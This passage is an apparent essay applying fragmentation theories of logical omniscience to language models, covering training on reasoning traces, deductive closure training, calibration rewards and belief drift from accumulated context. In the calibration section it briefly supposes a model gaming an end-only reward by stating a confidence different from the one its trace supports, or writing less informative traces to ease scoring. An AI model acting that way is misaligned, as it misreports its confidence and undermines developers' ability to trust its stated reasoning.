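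Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, do include the calculation. In their model, a person has to recognize only the obvious logical connections among the sentences she is attending to. She can be unaware of the others because Elga and Rayo treat each connection as a fact about how words such as "and" work, which could have been otherwise. She thinks by shifting her attention, and each shift makes another obvious fact available for her to conditionalize on. In their example, Dr Watson can pay £5 for a bet that wins £100 if a long formula is true. He works through its parts one at a time, discovers that it contradicts itself, and declines.

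### How well fragmentation describes a model

An access table for the model with the prime number might look like this:

| Situation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Asked at once whether 7,391 is prime | Yes |
| Asked at once whether 19 × 389 is 7,391 | Yes |
| Asked whether 7,391 is prime, with the trace in context | No |
| Asked at once whether 7,391 is prime, in a new conversation | Yes |

The first two rows fit the theory well, since they resemble the person who can't think of "dreamt" but recognizes it. The last row doesn't fit. In Elga and Rayo's model, each new logical fact updates every row of the table, so Watson would also reject the bet next week. They acknowledge that this assumes perfect memory. Human memory is imperfect but carries most conclusions from one situation to another, whereas a trace changes only the rows in which the model can still read it.

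Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, thinks that fragmentation is on the right track but too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, yet fail with seven or eight, and dividing a mind into fragments does not explain why. He suspects that the difficulty is retrieving information in the form a task requires. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise separates fragmentation from the view that deduction involves processing representations. For arithmetic, the second view seems closer to the truth. A model that says "yes" at once probably does not have "19 divides 7,391" stored anywhere, so it has to compute it, and it needs room to write out the steps.

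An evaluator can test which account fits a given question by giving the model a hint and room to write in separate trials. If the hint alone is enough, as with "dreamt", the model had the information but failed to retrieve it.

Some models can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so the two modes can be compared on the same weights. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about social intent but lowered it in several other categories. Elga and Rayo's model of thought does not allow for such losses, because each step in it adds correct information. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with impossible statistics influenced models almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off. The models could presumably have spotted at least some of the impossible figures if asked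 about them. Perhaps they never considered that question in their traces, and a trace can only bring together what the model considers in it.

But switching reasoning off does not reliably prevent it. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B sometimes left its reasoning block empty and then wrote phrases such as "wait" in the visible answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with reasoning switched off wrote longer answers than models with no reasoning mode. Forced answering is therefore a safer way to measure $F_0$.

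### Training on the model's own traces

To make a deduction last, a developer has to change the weights. The usual method is the same reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models in the first place. If the score $R_i$ is 1 when trace $i$ ends in the right answer and 0 when it does not, training adjusts the weights to increase

$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\,\log p(\text{trace}_i, \text{answer}_i \mid q)$$

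where $\bar R$ is the average score of the traces sampled for that question. (A simpler variant keeps only the traces with right answers and trains the model to imitate them.)

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at 7,391 and answers "no" in 12, so that the average score is 0.75. Four of its traces might fare as follows:

| Trace | Answer | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 19 × 389 | No | +0.25 |
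| Adds the digits wrongly and decides that 3 divides the number | No | +0.25 |
| Divides correctly up to 17, then stops with a credence of 0.62 in "prime" | Yes | −0.75 |
| Guesses without dividing | Yes | −0.75 |

The bad sum gets as much credit as the proof, and the third trace gets the same penalty as the guess, even though its credences were exactly right for the work it contained. Over many questions the method tends to favour reliable reasoning, but only because bad sums usually lead to wrong answers. No part of the score compares the model's credence at any step with what the steps so far support.

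What lasts is also mainly a habit. After training, the model is more likely to try another prime when 17 fails, but it may still be unable to say at once that 19 divides 7,391. Developers can train the immediate answer directly, though. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, let a model reason about questions with fixed options and recorded its answer probabilities at the end of the trace. They then trained the model to give those probabilities in its first token, using no answer key. On 10,938 questions from ten domains, the accuracy of the models changed as follows:

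| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | After training, in one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4% | 70.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.8% | 79.5% | 79.2% |

Of these methods, this one is the closest to a person remembering what she has worked out. But the gain spans so many subjects that it probably reflects better snap judgement in general rather than memory of particular deductions. Because the training uses no answer key, it preserves the conclusions of bad traces as well as good ones.

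### Teaching a model the consequences of its beliefs

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method for making a model's related beliefs agree. The researchers start from a seed statement and ask the model for statements that follow from it and statements that contradict it. The model rates how probable each statement is. A program then looks for the most probable set of true and false labels that respects the logical relations between the statements, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

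For example, suppose the seed is "7,391 is prime", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model then derives "19 does not divide 7,391", which it gives 0.2, and the contradicting statement "7,391 = 19 × 389", which it gives 0.9. If the seed is true, the derived statement must be true and the contradicting one false, so the product of the probabilities is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the most probable assignment of truth values makes the derived statement false and the contradicting one true, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The program therefore marks the seed as false, and the model learns to reject a statement it had rated more likely true than false.

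The experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Training without human labels raised its accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. When two claims could not both be true, the model accepted both 19% of the time, down from 34%. The logical step explains only part of the accuracy gain, since accuracy was already 80.0% when Akyürek and colleagues trained the model only on seed statements it had rated itself, and the two results' margins of error overlap.

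The method also helped the model draw consequences from new facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten invented facts, the model answered 0.7% of questions about their consequences correctly, compared with 41.7% after training on deductions that combined those facts with related knowledge. With 1,000 new facts, the best version reached only 15.4%. Models trained on "A's mother is B" are known to be bad at naming B's child, and with this method the share of correct answers rose from 2% to 48%. Akyürek and colleagues followed only one layer of consequences, so the method would not have reached a conclusion eight steps away.

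### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Two of the same researchers later worked on a reward for confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer, and subtract a Brier score from the usual reward. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

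This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence. The maximum is $p^2$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The choice of score matters because, with a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an absurd answer given with confidence 0 would score higher (0) than an answer with a 50% chance of being right given with confidence 0.5 (−0.19).

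Under this reward, the model that stopped after 17 and said "prime" with confidence 0.62 loses 0.38 points, while one that guessed "prime" with confidence 1 loses 1 point. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the new reward. Accuracy was similar, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On other kinds of question, the calibration error was 0.40 before either kind of training, 0.46 after ordinary training, and 0.21 after training with the new reward. Damani and colleagues also found that the model less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers in separate runs.

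The reward still applies only at the end, so a model could raise its credence to 0.95 through repetition, write 0.75 on the last line, and lose no reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) comes slightly closer to rewarding the reasoning steps by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. A developer could go further by cutting traces at random points and scoring the model's credence in a fixed claim at each cut. This would reward coherent updating along the way, because the credence with the best expected score at any cut is the one that the text so far supports. The method would need careful testing, because a model might learn to write less informative traces if that made its credences easier to score.

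### Conclusions that persist within a session

Within a conversation, a model may hold on to too much of what came earlier. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a long task, and then asked again with everything from the task still in context. Some models spent up to ten rounds debating safety questions and moral dilemmas with another model, or facing one that tried to persuade them. Others read up to 80,000 words by political writers or did research online, and answered 51 survey questions on politics before and after.

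GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views after debate and 72.7% after the most effective kind of persuasion. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 29.3%. The share of answers that changed after reading ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4, while research changed at most 10.8%. Stated views changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, but the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew longer. These figures count every changed answer, so they include some that would have changed if the researchers had asked the same question twice with nothing in between.

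A political book may contain evidence and good arguments, so a model that changes its answers after reading one may be updating rationally. To test whether the book's specific content caused the changes, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each survey question. With conservative texts chosen for this test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers when it read the full text, and the same share when the 200 most relevant sentences were blanked out. The researchers conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than specific information. That is plausible, though a long book can convey its position on a topic in many sentences that don't mention the topic.

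These experiments involve other people's arguments, not a model's own deductions, and Geng and colleagues leave open how long the shifts last. But a model's own conclusions stay in context in the same way. If it writes 3 × 3,577 = 10,733 early in a long session, the false product will still be there fifty pages later, and the model may reuse it without checking it. The model then risks treating an old guess as settled, in addition to the double counting that can occur within one trace.

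Assistants that save notes between conversations extend this risk to later conversations, but the notes can also preserve good deductions without retraining. If a note records only "7,391 is not prime", a new instance should give it the credence justified by the model's past searches, which was 0.92 in the earlier example. If the note also includes "19 × 389", the new instance can check the claim with one multiplication.
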